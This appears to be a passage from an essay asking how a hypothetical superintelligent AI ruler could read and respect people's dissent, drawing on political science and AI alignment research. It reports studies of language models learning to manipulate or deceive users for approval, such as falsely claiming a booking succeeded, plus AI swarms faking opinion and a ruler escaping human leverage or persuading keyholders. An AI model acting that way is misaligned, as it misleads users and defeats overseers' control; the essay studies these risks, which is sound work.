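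Kuran uses the model to explain why revolutions surprise people. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran's rule ended, the CIA judged his position to be very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted that the Shah would fall. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran argues that Eastern Europeans who hid their dislike of communism misled one another as well as their governments. In a 1990 survey, about three quarters of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise. Kuran's theory can explain such surprises more easily than it can predict them, because nobody can see beforehand how many people are waiting to join a revolt, or what would prompt them to join.

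A superintelligent ruler might work out people's private opinions from their faces and messages, so it might misjudge a frightened population less than the CIA did. But it would have to watch people closely, which would give them another reason to be afraid. It could instead survey them in a way that hides each person's opinion. Each resident tosses a coin in private, says "I'm unhappy" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 60% say they are unhappy, about 50% said so because they tossed heads. The other 10% are unhappy residents who tossed tails, and since only about half of the unhappy residents would toss tails, about 20% of all residents are unhappy. No single answer reveals that a resident is unhappy, as long as the ruler can't see the coin, and residents have to believe that it can't.

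Secrecy won't help people who think complaining is useless. In *Power and Powerlessness*, the sociologist John Gaventa (1982) studied Clear Fork Valley, a coal-mining area of Kentucky and Tennessee where people with obvious grievances seldom challenged the companies and officials above them. Gaventa thought this inaction could be an effect of power, though political scientists could take it as a sign that people accepted the system. The powerful win open disputes and keep other issues from coming up. People who have lost often enough may go from feeling hopeless to adapting to their situation, and stop thinking that it could change.

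The ruler could test for hopelessness by visibly acting on some complaints and seeing whether more arrive. It should also check for existing dissent that it has overlooked. In *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley* (2019), Gaventa argues that commentators who rushed to explain support for Donald Trump in rural Appalachia missed widespread resistance there, past and present.

### When the ruler calls objections adapted

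A ruler that can discount people's contentment because they have adapted to their circumstances can discount their objections for the same reason. Residents who refuse to leave the valley may love it only because they have never had anywhere better to live. If the ruler counted every silent resident as content and every objector as adapted, no response from the town could show that the ruler was wrong.

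The ruler would have less freedom to do this if it considered the direction in which people adapt. People tend to adjust to what they already have, which is a reason to discount some of their attachment to the valley before the move and some of their contentment with the new site afterwards. It is not a reason to discount complaints about the new site, because those residents are unhappy despite any tendency to adjust. Suppose that 95% of people would be content a year after a good move, and that 85% would be content a year after a bad one because so many would have adapted. A resident is then only about 1.1 times as likely to be content after a good move as after a bad one, but three times as likely to be unhappy after a bad move as after a good one. Some of the unhappy residents may still be homesick, so the ruler should ask again later.

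Philosophers have proposed ways to tell whether a preference is adapted. One is to check whether people keep it after getting more information, such as from the survey of the hillside or a visit to the new site. Another is to check whether they keep it when they have real alternatives. Elster argued that if someone wants to do something, and is free to do it and free not to, then necessity can't have shaped her want. A trial move that kept the old houses ready would give residents that freedom. A third is to check whether the person still endorses the preference once she understands how she came to have it, as the swimmer does.

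None of these tests is decisive. *When Microcredit Doesn’t Empower Poor Women* discusses women who still prefer a subordinate position after getting small loans that should have made them more independent. They may have adapted so deeply that one new option makes no difference. Or the loan may not give them a real alternative, if a woman who used it to defy her family would lose the respect of everyone she knows. A preference that changes is just as hard to interpret, since the ruler may have changed it deliberately.

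Who applies the tests therefore matters, because a ruler that applied them would also choose the information, decide which alternatives are real and interpret the result. Khader wants development workers to settle such questions with the people concerned, who know which options they could use. In the valley, residents and someone independent of the ruler could agree on the tests before anyone knows the answers, and apply them to contented people as well as objectors.

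How the ruler uses the result also matters. *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of Khader's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, notes that it seems cruel to take from oppressed people what they say they prefer. Taking it away is often unnecessary. A government that suspects women have got used to dirty water can supply clean water and let them decide whether to use it. The ruler can likewise open the new site without closing the old one, unless the hillside is about to collapse. In that case it would have to decide before anyone could find out whether the residents would still have chosen the valley.

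## What is dissent worth when the ruler can shape or fake it?

Adaptation can quieten people without anyone intending it. A ruler can also quieten them deliberately by persuading them to drop their objections, and it can drown out the remaining objections with fake ones. Either tactic would make dissent less informative, though how much less depends on how the ruler carries it out.

### Two ways to reduce complaints

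If nobody tries to influence the 10,000 residents of the valley, 20% will object to a bad move and 2% to a good one. Here is how many objections the ruler would receive if it left people alone, and if it persuaded them in two different ways:

| What the ruler does | Objections to a bad move | Objections to a good move |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves people alone | 2,000 | 200 |
| Persuades 95% of objectors | 100 | 10 |
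| Persuades people until only 1% object | 100 | 100 |

In the second row, persuasion silences most objectors whether or not the move is good, as fear would. An objection from a randomly chosen resident is as strong a sign of a bad move as before, but the ruler hears far fewer objections. If it asks ten random residents about a bad move, the chance that at least one objects falls from 89% to about 10%. It would have to ask about 220 to restore the 89% chance. The ruler could also misread the total number of objections. If it didn't allow for the effect of its own persuasion, it would see that a bad move drew 100 objections, fewer than the 200 it expects for a good one, and conclude that the move was good.

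In the third row, the ruler can't use the number of objections to distinguish the bad move from the good one. The only evidence of the difference is that it talked 1,900 people out of opposing the bad move and only 100 out of opposing the good one. A ruler that recorded objections before answering them would still have this information, but someone who saw only the final total would not.

A ruler rewarded for keeping complaints low has a reason to behave as in the third row. It could reduce complaints by finding a better site, but talking to people may take less effort and would earn the same reward.

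### When an AI can change its judges

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. AI developers usually assume that one fixed reward function describes what a person wants. But in this model, the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, θ, which the AI's actions can change.

In their main example, Bob doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories. The first time it does, he gives the action a score of −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives each further conspiracy theory a score of +100. Suppose the AI tries to maximise the sum of the scores Bob gives at the time:

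total reward = R(action 1, judged by θ₁) + R(action 2, judged by θ₂) + …

The second score cancels the first, and from the third step onwards the AI gains from having changed Bob. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead therefore does best by turning him into a conspiracy theorist. Afterwards he is satisfied and has no complaints. The valley's ruler could similarly accept one year of protest in return for many years of contentment.

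The numbers alone don't show that this is wrong. The same scores could describe a good physiotherapist if we replaced the conspiracy theories with exercises that an injured man hates at first and later values.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI should satisfy, and found problems with all of them. Five of the rules differ mainly in which version of the person they let judge the AI:

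| Who judges the AI's actions | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person as she is at each moment | The AI gains by making her easier to please |
| The person as she is at the end | The AI can ignore everything she wanted earlier |
| The person as she was at the start | The AI can hold her to views she would have outgrown |
| The person as she would have become without the AI | The AI can't help her to improve on that |
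| Every version of her, each with a veto | The AI may be allowed to do nothing at all |

Even under the third rule, the AI may change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one if he succeeded. An AI that served his original ambition would change him into someone who wished it hadn't. Making the AI give less weight to long-term results doesn't reliably help either, because some harmful influence, such as clickbait, brings immediate rewards.

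### Evidence from existing models

Language models can learn to manipulate the people who rate them, at least in simulations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to win approval from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and got an error the user couldn't see. It learned to claim it had made the booking, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway.

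In another setting, the model acted as a therapist, and only 2% of its users would reward it for encouraging harmful behaviour. It learned to recognise those users from clues about their personalities and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them. A ruler that did this would be hard to catch. An auditor who interviewed 50 residents at random would have about a 36% chance of meeting none of the 2%, and any she did meet might be pleased with the ruler.

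Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the manipulation. Adding ordinary safety training barely reduced it but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The users in these experiments were themselves language models, and some reacted in ways that few real people would.

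In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, during one week of December 2025. Two of the researchers worked at Anthropic. They looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or lead them to make judgements or take actions that didn't reflect their own values. The most common severe risk, that of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. The model rarely invented falsehoods, and more often agreed emphatically with what people already suspected.

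Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with these risks more often than to conversations in general. The same was true of conversations where the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and most of those users expressed continued belief rather than regret. But users who sent messages the AI had written, and then felt that the words weren't their own, often complained. A ruler that relied on complaints would therefore learn about this harm much more readily than about the harm of false beliefs.

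These figures are rough. The classifier made mistakes, and it analysed only single conversations, so it would have missed anyone who regretted something later and never told the AI. The researchers also could not tell how the same users would have rated better answers. Users favoured the risky conversations, but in a separate test, a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness neither clearly encouraged nor discouraged such behaviour. So training on human approval need not push a model towards manipulation, but it may not push it away either.

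### Influence compared with what?

To limit a ruler's influence on people's preferences, someone has to say what those preferences would otherwise have been. Carroll and colleagues compare against a case in which the AI does nothing. That makes sense for a chatbot that people can switch off, but it is much less clear what doing nothing would mean for a ruler. If the ruler keeps quiet about the landslide risk, residents will go on believing that the hillside is safe. If it publishes its survey, its choice of what to put on the first page will also influence what they believe.

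Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude from research in psychology and economics that systems that structure people's interactions "are never neutral." They would limit an AI's influence instead of trying to eliminate it:

influence at one time = distance between people's expected preferences under the AI's policy and under a baseline policy

The sum of these distances over time must stay within an influence budget, and the distance at any one time must stay below a separate limit. Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of baseline open. For an AI tutor, they suggest a human tutor might be a better baseline than no tutoring. They also warn that a baseline of no intervention can protect preferences that come from addiction or discrimination.

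The choice of baseline can decide whether the ruler has broken the rule. Suppose 30% of residents would support the move if they heard nothing about it, 55% after reading the survey, and 70% after listening to the ruler's speeches. The speeches raise support by 40 percentage points compared with silence but by only 15 compared with the survey, so a 20-point limit would forbid them only if silence were the baseline. The formula also compares expected preferences, so if the ruler applied it to the town's average, making half the residents more hostile and half more enthusiastic could count as no influence.

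It may also matter why people changed their minds. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI should follow some changes in people's moral preferences and ignore others, which requires understanding what caused them. A resident's new opinion deserves more weight if she thought about the survey for a month than if she was tired when the ruler called. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that values also shift between generations and when conditions change, so a ruler that held the town to its founders' opinions would be exerting influence too.

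The ruler could still measure the effect of its persuasion without finding a neutral baseline. It could choose 500 residents by lot and survey them without trying to persuade them. If the original rates hold, about 100 of them would object to a bad move and about 10 to a good one. Even if the ruler then persuaded nearly everyone else not to complain, these 500 would still give it a useful signal. They would hear some of its arguments from neighbours, and the lottery couldn't undo years of earlier influence. But comparing the two groups would show roughly how much of the town's agreement came from the latest round of persuasion.

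### Fabricated opinion

A government can also shape what people seem to think by posing as them. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) analysed leaked emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people. The emails contained 43,757 posts that people had written on the government's instructions while posing as ordinary citizens. King and colleagues estimated from these that people write 448 million such posts a year across China.

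The writers almost never argued with the government's critics, although most observers had believed they did. They mostly posted patriotic slogans and other cheerful material, often in coordinated bursts, which King and colleagues interpret as an attempt to distract people from subjects that might lead to protest. Chinese censors similarly allow a good deal of criticism of officials, which can help the central government manage those officials, but suppress discussions that could lead people to act together. The government can therefore learn from dissent while preventing critics from putting pressure on it, and harsh criticism on a public forum doesn't show that people are free to resist.

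People were bad at spotting fake posts written for the government. King and colleagues examined 128 posts by users whom others had accused of writing them, and found that 65% were political arguments or taunts aimed at foreign countries. Only 5% were cheerleading, which is typical of the posts actually written for the government. The accused included a comedian, a lawyer and a blogger known for criticising the government.

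The ruler might also fake foolish objections to discredit the real ones, or stage a debate that it was sure to win. Someone else might fake objections to block a good plan. Suppose a landowner who wanted the town to stay sent 1,800 fake objections to a good move. The ruler would receive 2,000 in total, the same as for a bad move. If the landowner sent them for good and bad moves alike, the totals would be 3,800 for a bad move and 2,000 for a good one, a ratio of only 1.9. Persuading 95% of objectors left the ratio at ten, so adding fake objections can destroy more information than removing most of the real ones.

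AI could make such fakes much more convincing. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe groups of AI agents that keep consistent identities, work towards a shared goal in different styles, and adjust to how people respond. In the 2016 Russian campaign on Twitter, which people ran by hand, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to be cheaper and more adaptable than campaigns run by hand. Much of this is a forecast. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper about Africa, finds that the components are emerging but that nobody has shown that fully autonomous swarms are widely used. It distinguishes these swarms from sets of AI personas that human operators still largely direct.

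Schroeder and colleagues worry particularly about independence. A crowd's judgement can beat an expert's only if its members don't all make the same mistakes, and a swarm can make one operator's opinion look like hundreds of separate ones. If three randomly chosen residents all objected, the ruler's odds that the move is good would fall from 99:1 to about 1:10. If the ruler mistook three personas for three such residents, it would lower its odds by the same amount even though it hadn't heard from any residents.

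### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

A ruler might also invent objections to test its plans before anyone gets hurt. People do this when they appoint a devil's advocate to argue against what the group prefers. Experiments suggest that a devil's advocate works less well than someone who really disagrees.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared sincere dissent with role-played dissent. In one experiment, described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), participants discussed how much compensation someone should receive. They read arguments that they thought came from other participants, but the experimenters had written them in advance. One supposed participant argued for a higher sum than the rest. Some people believed this was her real opinion, and others believed the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. Her arguments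 were identical in both cases, but people who thought she was playing a role mostly came up with more reasons for their original view.

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) then measured the number and quality of solutions groups produced. Groups did better with a sincere dissenter than with a devil's advocate, whether the advocate's real opinion matched the role, contradicted it or was unknown. So even someone who believes what she is arguing may have less effect once she has been assigned to argue it. If the ruler appointed the valley's most stubborn critic as official objector, her neighbours might take her less seriously.

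Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found a similar difference among 201 employees and managers. Groups of three tended to look for information that supported the option they already preferred, and real disagreement among the members reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared two formal ways of staging dissent, devil's advocacy and dialectic inquiry, in 25 groups. The groups with devil's advocates worked from better assumptions but took longer to produce a plan.

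One explanation, which Nemeth gives in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that a person who truly believes something different stimulates your own thinking. A superintelligence might not need that stimulus. It could examine an argument equally carefully no matter who made it, and if a simulated resident suggested that the spring might run dry in August, it could check.

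But a simulated objection can't replace a real one as evidence. A devil's advocate objects to good and bad plans alike because that is her job, so her objecting is no evidence about whether a plan is good (its likelihood ratio is 1). Only the content of her objection can help. Simulated residents also wouldn't know anything about the valley that the ruler doesn't.

The ruler could test its simulated objectors on earlier plans that went wrong, giving them only the information it had at the time. Suppose that in 20 such cases, residents had pointed out the error in 12 and the simulations found it in 9, with 7 cases on both lists. Using both would have caught 14 errors, 2 more than the residents caught alone, but replacing the residents with simulations would have missed 5 that the residents caught. The ruler should also count how often the simulations raised false alarms about good plans.

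### Telling real dissent from staged dissent

A ruler that honestly wants to know what the town thinks can avoid most fakes by choosing whom to ask. A swarm can send thousands of messages, but it can't answer the door when an investigator visits a randomly chosen house. The residents have a harder problem, because the ruler may be staging the dissent itself. It could also rig the survey, so they would need someone independent to choose the houses and report the answers.

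Software that looks for suspicious coordination would help separate real messages from fake ones. Suppose a detector removes 95% of the 1,800 fakes that arrive whether or not the move is good, along with 5% of the real objections. About 1,990 messages would remain for a bad move and 280 for a good one, which raises the ratio from 1.9 to about 7. But the detector would also remove 100 real objections to a bad move. Schroeder and colleagues note that genuine grassroots campaigns can look coordinated too, and that attackers will learn to imitate them. If the ruler controlled the detector, it could dismiss any inconvenient protest as the work of bots.

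Exposing fakes also has a drawback, because people who learn that many voices are false may stop believing the rest. Schroeder and colleagues expect platforms and users to respond by favoring celebrities and verified accounts. In the valley, people might listen more to the mayor and the doctor, and the elderly man would be even less likely to be heard.

Requiring everyone to prove who they are would keep out most fakes, but it would expose people who are safe only if they speak anonymously. Schroeder and colleagues suggest verifying people first and then letting them post anonymously. The town could do this without software. Residents would show their faces at the door of the town hall and then draw a numbered slip from a box, so that nobody knew who had which number. Each slip would allow one objection in a public register. If there were more objections than slips, residents would know that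 someone had added fakes, and anyone could look up her own number to check that her objection was there and correctly worded. The people at the door would have to be independent of the ruler, and a superintelligence might still recognise someone from her writing.

None of this would reveal that the ruler had steered real people. It could encourage a popular resident to campaign about the colour of the new houses until nobody was talking about the spring. Every objection would come from a real person who meant it, but the town would be arguing about the wrong thing. Drawing some of the topics for public meetings by lot from the register would make this harder, because the spring could come up however few people were talking about it. It would also help to hold the meetings in person, where residents can see who is speaking. Meeting would also make it easier for them to act together, so a ruler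 that wanted their information but not their resistance might try to prevent it.

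## What leverage do people keep when the ruler does not need them?

Residents who meet in the town hall can plan a strike or agree to block the road, but their leverage depends on what the ruler would lose if they went ahead. Governments have usually needed people to work, pay taxes and fight, so people could hurt them by refusing. A superintelligent ruler that got all of this from machines might lose nothing if people refused.

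### Exit, voice and loyalty

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman described what people do when a firm, an organisation or a state they rely on gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. He used "loyalty" to mean an attachment that makes people more likely to stay and complain.

Hirschman had in mind accidental decline, which the people in charge would want to fix if they knew about it, so complaints can work just by informing them. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) starts instead with a government that has deliberately taken something from a citizen. The government already knows what it has done, so she needs leverage to get back what she lost.

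They also use two of Hirschman's terms differently. For them, a citizen shows loyalty if she accepts the loss and carries on as before, usually because she is powerless to do anything else. Exit includes going abroad, but also any way of withholding support from the government, such as working less or moving her savings.

### A citizen, a government and an orchard

Suppose a government takes a woman's orchard. Clark and colleagues set the value of what it took at 1, and the value to her of submitting at 0. The other values can vary:

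- E is what she gets by leaving.
- c is what it costs her to protest, in time or in the risk of prison.
- L is what the government gains by keeping her as a loyal citizen, such as her future taxes.

If she protests, the government either returns the orchard or ignores her. If it ignores her, she then leaves or submits. With the invented values E = 0.4 and c = 0.2, the payoffs are:

| What happens | Citizen | Government | Government if L = 1.5 | Government if L = 0 |
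|---|---|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | E = 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| She submits at once | 0 | 1 + L | 2.5 | 1 |
| She protests and gets the orchard back | 1 − c = 0.8 | L | 1.5 | 0 |
| She protests, is ignored and leaves | E − c = 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| She protests, is ignored and submits | −c = −0.2 | 1 + L | 2.5 | 1 |

We can predict what each will do by working backwards from the last move. If the government ignores her protest, she will leave, because 0.2 is better than −0.2. A government with L = 1.5 foresees this. It would get 1 by ignoring her and 1.5 by returning the orchard, so it returns the orchard. She foresees that and protests, because 0.8 is better than the 0.4 she would get by leaving at once.

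Now suppose she has nowhere good to go, so E is −0.5. If the government ignores her, she will submit, and it will keep both the orchard and a loyal citizen, for a payoff of 2.5. It therefore ignores her even though it needs her, and she has no reason to protest. In this game, a protest works only if the government needs the citizen more than it wants what it took (L is above 1) and she would leave if ignored (E is above 0).

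Clark and colleagues give the example of East Germany, whose government knew by 1961 that it relied on its citizens to keep the economy going and built the Berlin Wall to stop them leaving. For most of the next 28 years few people protested, and most observers thought the government was stable and didn't depend much on its citizens' support. In May 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, which gave East Germans a way out. They began protesting in large numbers, and the government eventually opened the Wall. Kuran's explanation, that people had been hiding their opinions from one another, could also be true.

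A government may need some people and not others. From 1876 to 1929, Mexican governments looked after industries that relied on advanced technology and highly skilled people, who could take their skills elsewhere. The same governments preyed on the rest of the population. If the valley's ruler still needed a few dozen engineers, those engineers might keep their orchards while everyone else lost theirs.

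### When the ruler needs nobody

The last column of the table shows what changes when L falls to zero. The government gets nothing by returning the orchard and 1 by ignoring the woman, whether she leaves or stays. Her protest would fail even if she could speak freely, without any loss to herself (c = 0), and the best she could get would still be the 0.4 from leaving. Clark and colleagues assume that L is above zero, but a government that depended on her somewhat would still ignore her as long as it valued the orchard at least as much as her loyalty, which is true for any L up to 1.

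A dissenter could not move abroad if one ruler governed the whole world. She could still stop working or paying taxes, but this would hurt the ruler only if it needed her work or money. If it needed neither, she would have lost both the option to leave and the economic leverage that made her protest effective.

She might have some hope if the ruler wanted her consent for its own sake. L would then be above zero even if her work were worthless to the ruler. But her influence would last only as long as the ruler kept caring about her consent. This also leaves open whether a ruler would choose to let people overrule it.

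Bluffing would also be harder against a superintelligence. Suppose a government with L = 1.5 faces 1,000 protesters, of whom 700 would leave if ignored, and it can't tell which. Ignoring a protester would bring it 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2.5 = 1.45 on average, slightly less than the 1.5 it gets by giving in. So it gives in to all of them, including the 300 who would have stayed because they had nowhere to go. A ruler that could predict who would leave would give in only to the 700 who would.

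The game leaves out an important kind of protest, one that continues until the government gives in, such as a blockade. Clark and colleagues assume that a protest harms the government equally whether or not the government gives in, which fits a march that is over by the time the government decides. If the government would lose more than 1 by holding out against a blockade, it does better to return the orchard, even when L is zero and nobody can leave.

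*Taking Voice Seriously* makes a similar criticism of the game. It argues that people can also gain power when leaving is very hard, because they are then more likely to act together, and that they are worst off when leaving is neither easy nor very hard. People who cannot leave are therefore not necessarily helpless, but what they do together must still hurt the ruler's interests.

Researchers have also had trouble testing Hirschman's ideas. *Exit, voice and loyalty*, a 2000 review, found the results until then "somewhat disappointing" and argued that his terms needed finer distinctions. The game helps show what leverage depends on, but not how often protests succeed.

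### Gradual disempowerment

Something like a fall in L could happen without any AI seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have served people's interests largely because they needed those people. Governments had a reason to build schools when the economy needed skilled workers, and to extend political rights when they drew their armies from the population. Even dictators have needed human police and soldiers, who can refuse orders or stand aside during a coup.

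People have also influenced governments openly, by voting and campaigning. Kulveit and colleagues think that the hidden influence that comes from being needed may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it. If AI systems do most of the work, governments could raise most of their money by taxing AI companies' profits. They could replace police and soldiers with machines and use AI to predict unrest and stop it early. Elections might continue, but a government would lose less by ignoring the result or by taking away people's rights.

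People can lose leverage without anyone planning it. A company that keeps people in jobs that AI does better will lose business to one that doesn't, and a state that relies on human soldiers may fall behind its rivals. Both can have good reasons to replace people, and each time they do, people lose a little more leverage.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with "rentier states", which live on income from resources such as oil. These governments have less need to tax their citizens, so they have less reason to give them a say. They can also use the money to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal. Clark and colleagues explain the pattern with their game, in which oil income makes a government less dependent on its people. They argue that the effect depends on the share of the government's revenue that comes from oil, not on how much oil it has.

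By the same reasoning, people could lose leverage without becoming poorer. Suppose the valley's residents pay 10 million pounds a year in taxes and AI companies pay another 10 million. If the companies' payments grow to 990 million, the residents' share of the revenue falls from 50% to 1%, although they pay as much as before.

The comparison with oil states has limits. They often keep taxes low and spend generously on their citizens, so they are stronger evidence that people can lose political influence than that their standard of living will fall. They also need people to run their ministries and staff their armies, so a ruler that needed nobody would be a more extreme case.

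### Do people need to be needed?

One objection is that rulers have done some of their worst deeds because they needed people. Slaveholders wanted the work of the people they enslaved, and East Germany walled its citizens in because it couldn't do without them. A ruler that needs nobody's work has no reason to force anyone to work. If making everyone comfortable also takes very little of its resources, a little goodwill might be enough for it to do so.

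This is a good reply to the claim that such a ruler would be sure to treat people badly, but the ruler could still want things that people use. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems might compete with humans for land, energy and raw materials. A ruler with no use for the valley's residents might leave them in peace for fifty years and then want the valley for a data centre.

Another objection is that different parts of society could keep one another in check. For example, voters could tax AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that these parts can also influence one another in ways that harm people, as when tobacco companies used their wealth to sway governments and public opinion. Sharing out the money would protect people's incomes, but it would give the state leverage over them, because they would come to depend on the state just as it stopped depending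 on them.

People might instead keep their influence by owning shares in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that ownership isn't enough when the economy is changing quickly. England's landed aristocrats, for example, began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. A shareholder also needs someone to enforce her rights, and in the valley that would be the ruler.

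Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people can hand decisions to AI without being permanently disempowered. They might keep the right to decide, the means to replace the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. They would be permanently disempowered only if they also lost every realistic way of getting their influence back. The valley could let an AI run its water supply for decades without losing control of it, as long as someone in the town could still run the pumps.

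In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) doubts that people would keep such abilities without practice. Institutions that treat human judgement as a slow and expensive step will tend to cut it, and then have fewer people who can question the AI. In Sahoo's simulation, an irreversible loss of human ability occurred after 15–20 years. Giving people ways to contest decisions and guaranteeing a minimum of attention for high-impact problems delayed this loss to 25–35 years. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they are weak evidence about timing. The worry about practice is more convincing, since people do lose skills they never use.

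### Threatening Chinese officials

People can have some influence over officials they can't vote out. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, tested this by posting requests for help on the websites of 2,103 Chinese county governments. Each post appeared to come from an unemployed man with a sick mother and a son at school. He said his local committee had rejected his application for a minimum income benefit, and he asked the county to help.

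The researchers randomly assigned each county one of four versions of the post. The first contained only the request. In the second, the man added that people around him had the same problem and that they would work out what to do together if the county didn't help. In the third, he said he would have to report the matter to higher officials. In the fourth, he said he was a loyal, long-standing member of the Communist Party.

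| Version of the request | Counties that replied |
|---|---|
| Request only | 32% |
| Hint of collective action | about 42% |
| Threat to tell higher officials | about 40% |
| Claim of party loyalty | about 36% |

Both threats had clear effects, but the difference between those effects could be due to chance, as could the effect of claiming loyalty. Both threats also brought more replies with detailed advice. The hint of collective action raised the share of counties that replied in public from 21% to about 32%, while the threat to tell superiors had a smaller and less certain effect. Chen and colleagues suggest that an official who fears a protest wants everyone with the same problem to see his answer, while one who fears his boss prefers to handle it quietly.

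The hint was so mild that most people who commented on the design beforehand expected it to have no effect. However, the experiment measured only written replies, which take officials little effort, so it can't show whether a threat would have helped a real family get the money.

The threats probably worked because superiors decide whether county officials are promoted, and a protest can damage those officials' careers or disrupt their work. A superintelligent ruler would have no superior, and a small protest might not disrupt anything it cared about. But it might run the valley through less capable AI systems or human managers and use complaints to check on them, much as higher officials in China can use complaints to check on counties. A resident could then get a careless manager corrected, but she could not report the ruler to anyone.

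### Controlling something the ruler needs

People would have leverage over the ruler if they controlled something it couldn't easily replace. Suppose the residents operate a hydroelectric dam that powers the ruler's computers. They could threaten to shut down the dam unless the ruler cancels the move.

Shutting down the dam corresponds to exit in the orchard game, so the threat is credible only if the residents would rather carry it out than submit. If the dam also powers the town's hospital, the ruler may expect them to back down. They would be in a stronger position if the hospital had its own generator.

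The residents would also have to keep physical control of the dam. Legal ownership wouldn't help if the ruler's machines could open the gates and its courts settled any dispute. The residents would lose their leverage once the ruler had another source of electricity, so they would also need to stop it from building one. Both would be hard to sustain against a ruler that can foresee their threats and design new power stations.

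### Rival powers

A rival state, or another AI of similar strength, could give residents somewhere to go. In the game this raises E, which makes them better off, but it doesn't raise L. If the ruler doesn't need the residents, it can let them leave and keep the orchards, so having a rival to flee to doesn't make their protests more effective.

A rival could do more by acting on the residents' behalf, for example by refusing to trade with the ruler until it returned what it had taken. The rival would need a reason to care about the residents and enough strength that the ruler couldn't ignore it. The two powers would also have to stay roughly equal and not settle their differences in a way that harmed the residents.

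Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between states to push them to rely more on AI. A state that limited its use of AI to protect its people's influence might become too weak to protect them at all. They therefore think limits on AI would need international agreement, and even then would probably be only stopgaps, because the more people lose by keeping to a limit, the more reason they have to get round it.

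### Limits set before the ruler takes over

People have most leverage over a future ruler while it, or whoever is building it, still needs their work, electricity and permission. Clark and colleagues explain why a government might accept limits at that stage. If the government expects to need people less in future, people have no reason to believe its promises and may refuse to invest. The government can get what it needs from them now by setting up institutions that will bind it later.

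Democratic institutions can survive after a government stops relying on its citizens for most of its money. Clark and colleagues note that oil income has not undermined democracy in Norway, Canada, Britain or the United States, where these institutions were well established before the money arrived. But those governments have always needed people. A Norwegian prime minister who cancelled an election would still need police officers and civil servants to go along with it.

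A limit on a ruler that needs no human help would have to work without anyone's cooperation. Rost argues that the power to shut such a ruler down must be technically guaranteed as well as written into law, and that the people who hold it must be able to use it with the abilities they have. A court that had to prove the ruler's geology wrong would never stop the move, but it might if it could delay the demolition for a year without giving reasons and the machines couldn't start without the judges' keys.

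The ruler could try to persuade the people who hold the keys. Suppose 20 residents each hold one, and the ruler has a 90% chance of persuading each of them independently. It will almost certainly succeed if it needs only a majority, but its chance falls to about 12% if it needs all 20. That chance could be higher, because one very good argument might persuade everyone, and a ruler that can predict people might influence who gets the keys.

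Requiring all 20 keys would also let a single mistaken resident block a good plan. If each holder had a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, at least one would refuse about 64% of good plans. The harm would be smaller if the keys controlled only actions that can't be undone, such as demolishing the old houses, and if a refusal expired after a year.

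## Would the ruler have reason to let people overrule it?

A ruler that needs nothing from people might still let them overrule it if it wanted what was good for them and wasn't sure what that was. Computer scientists have studied this with a simple model in which a person can switch off a robot.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants whatever is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. When it considers an action, it can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait while she decides whether to switch it off. She can't write down everything she wants, but she knows how good the action would be for her.

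value of deferring = expected value if she decides − expected value of acting at once or of switching off, whichever is higher

Switching the robot off has a value of zero. If the human never makes mistakes, the robot can't lose by deferring to her, because she will stop it only when the action would do harm. It gains by deferring if it is unsure whether the action would do good or harm.

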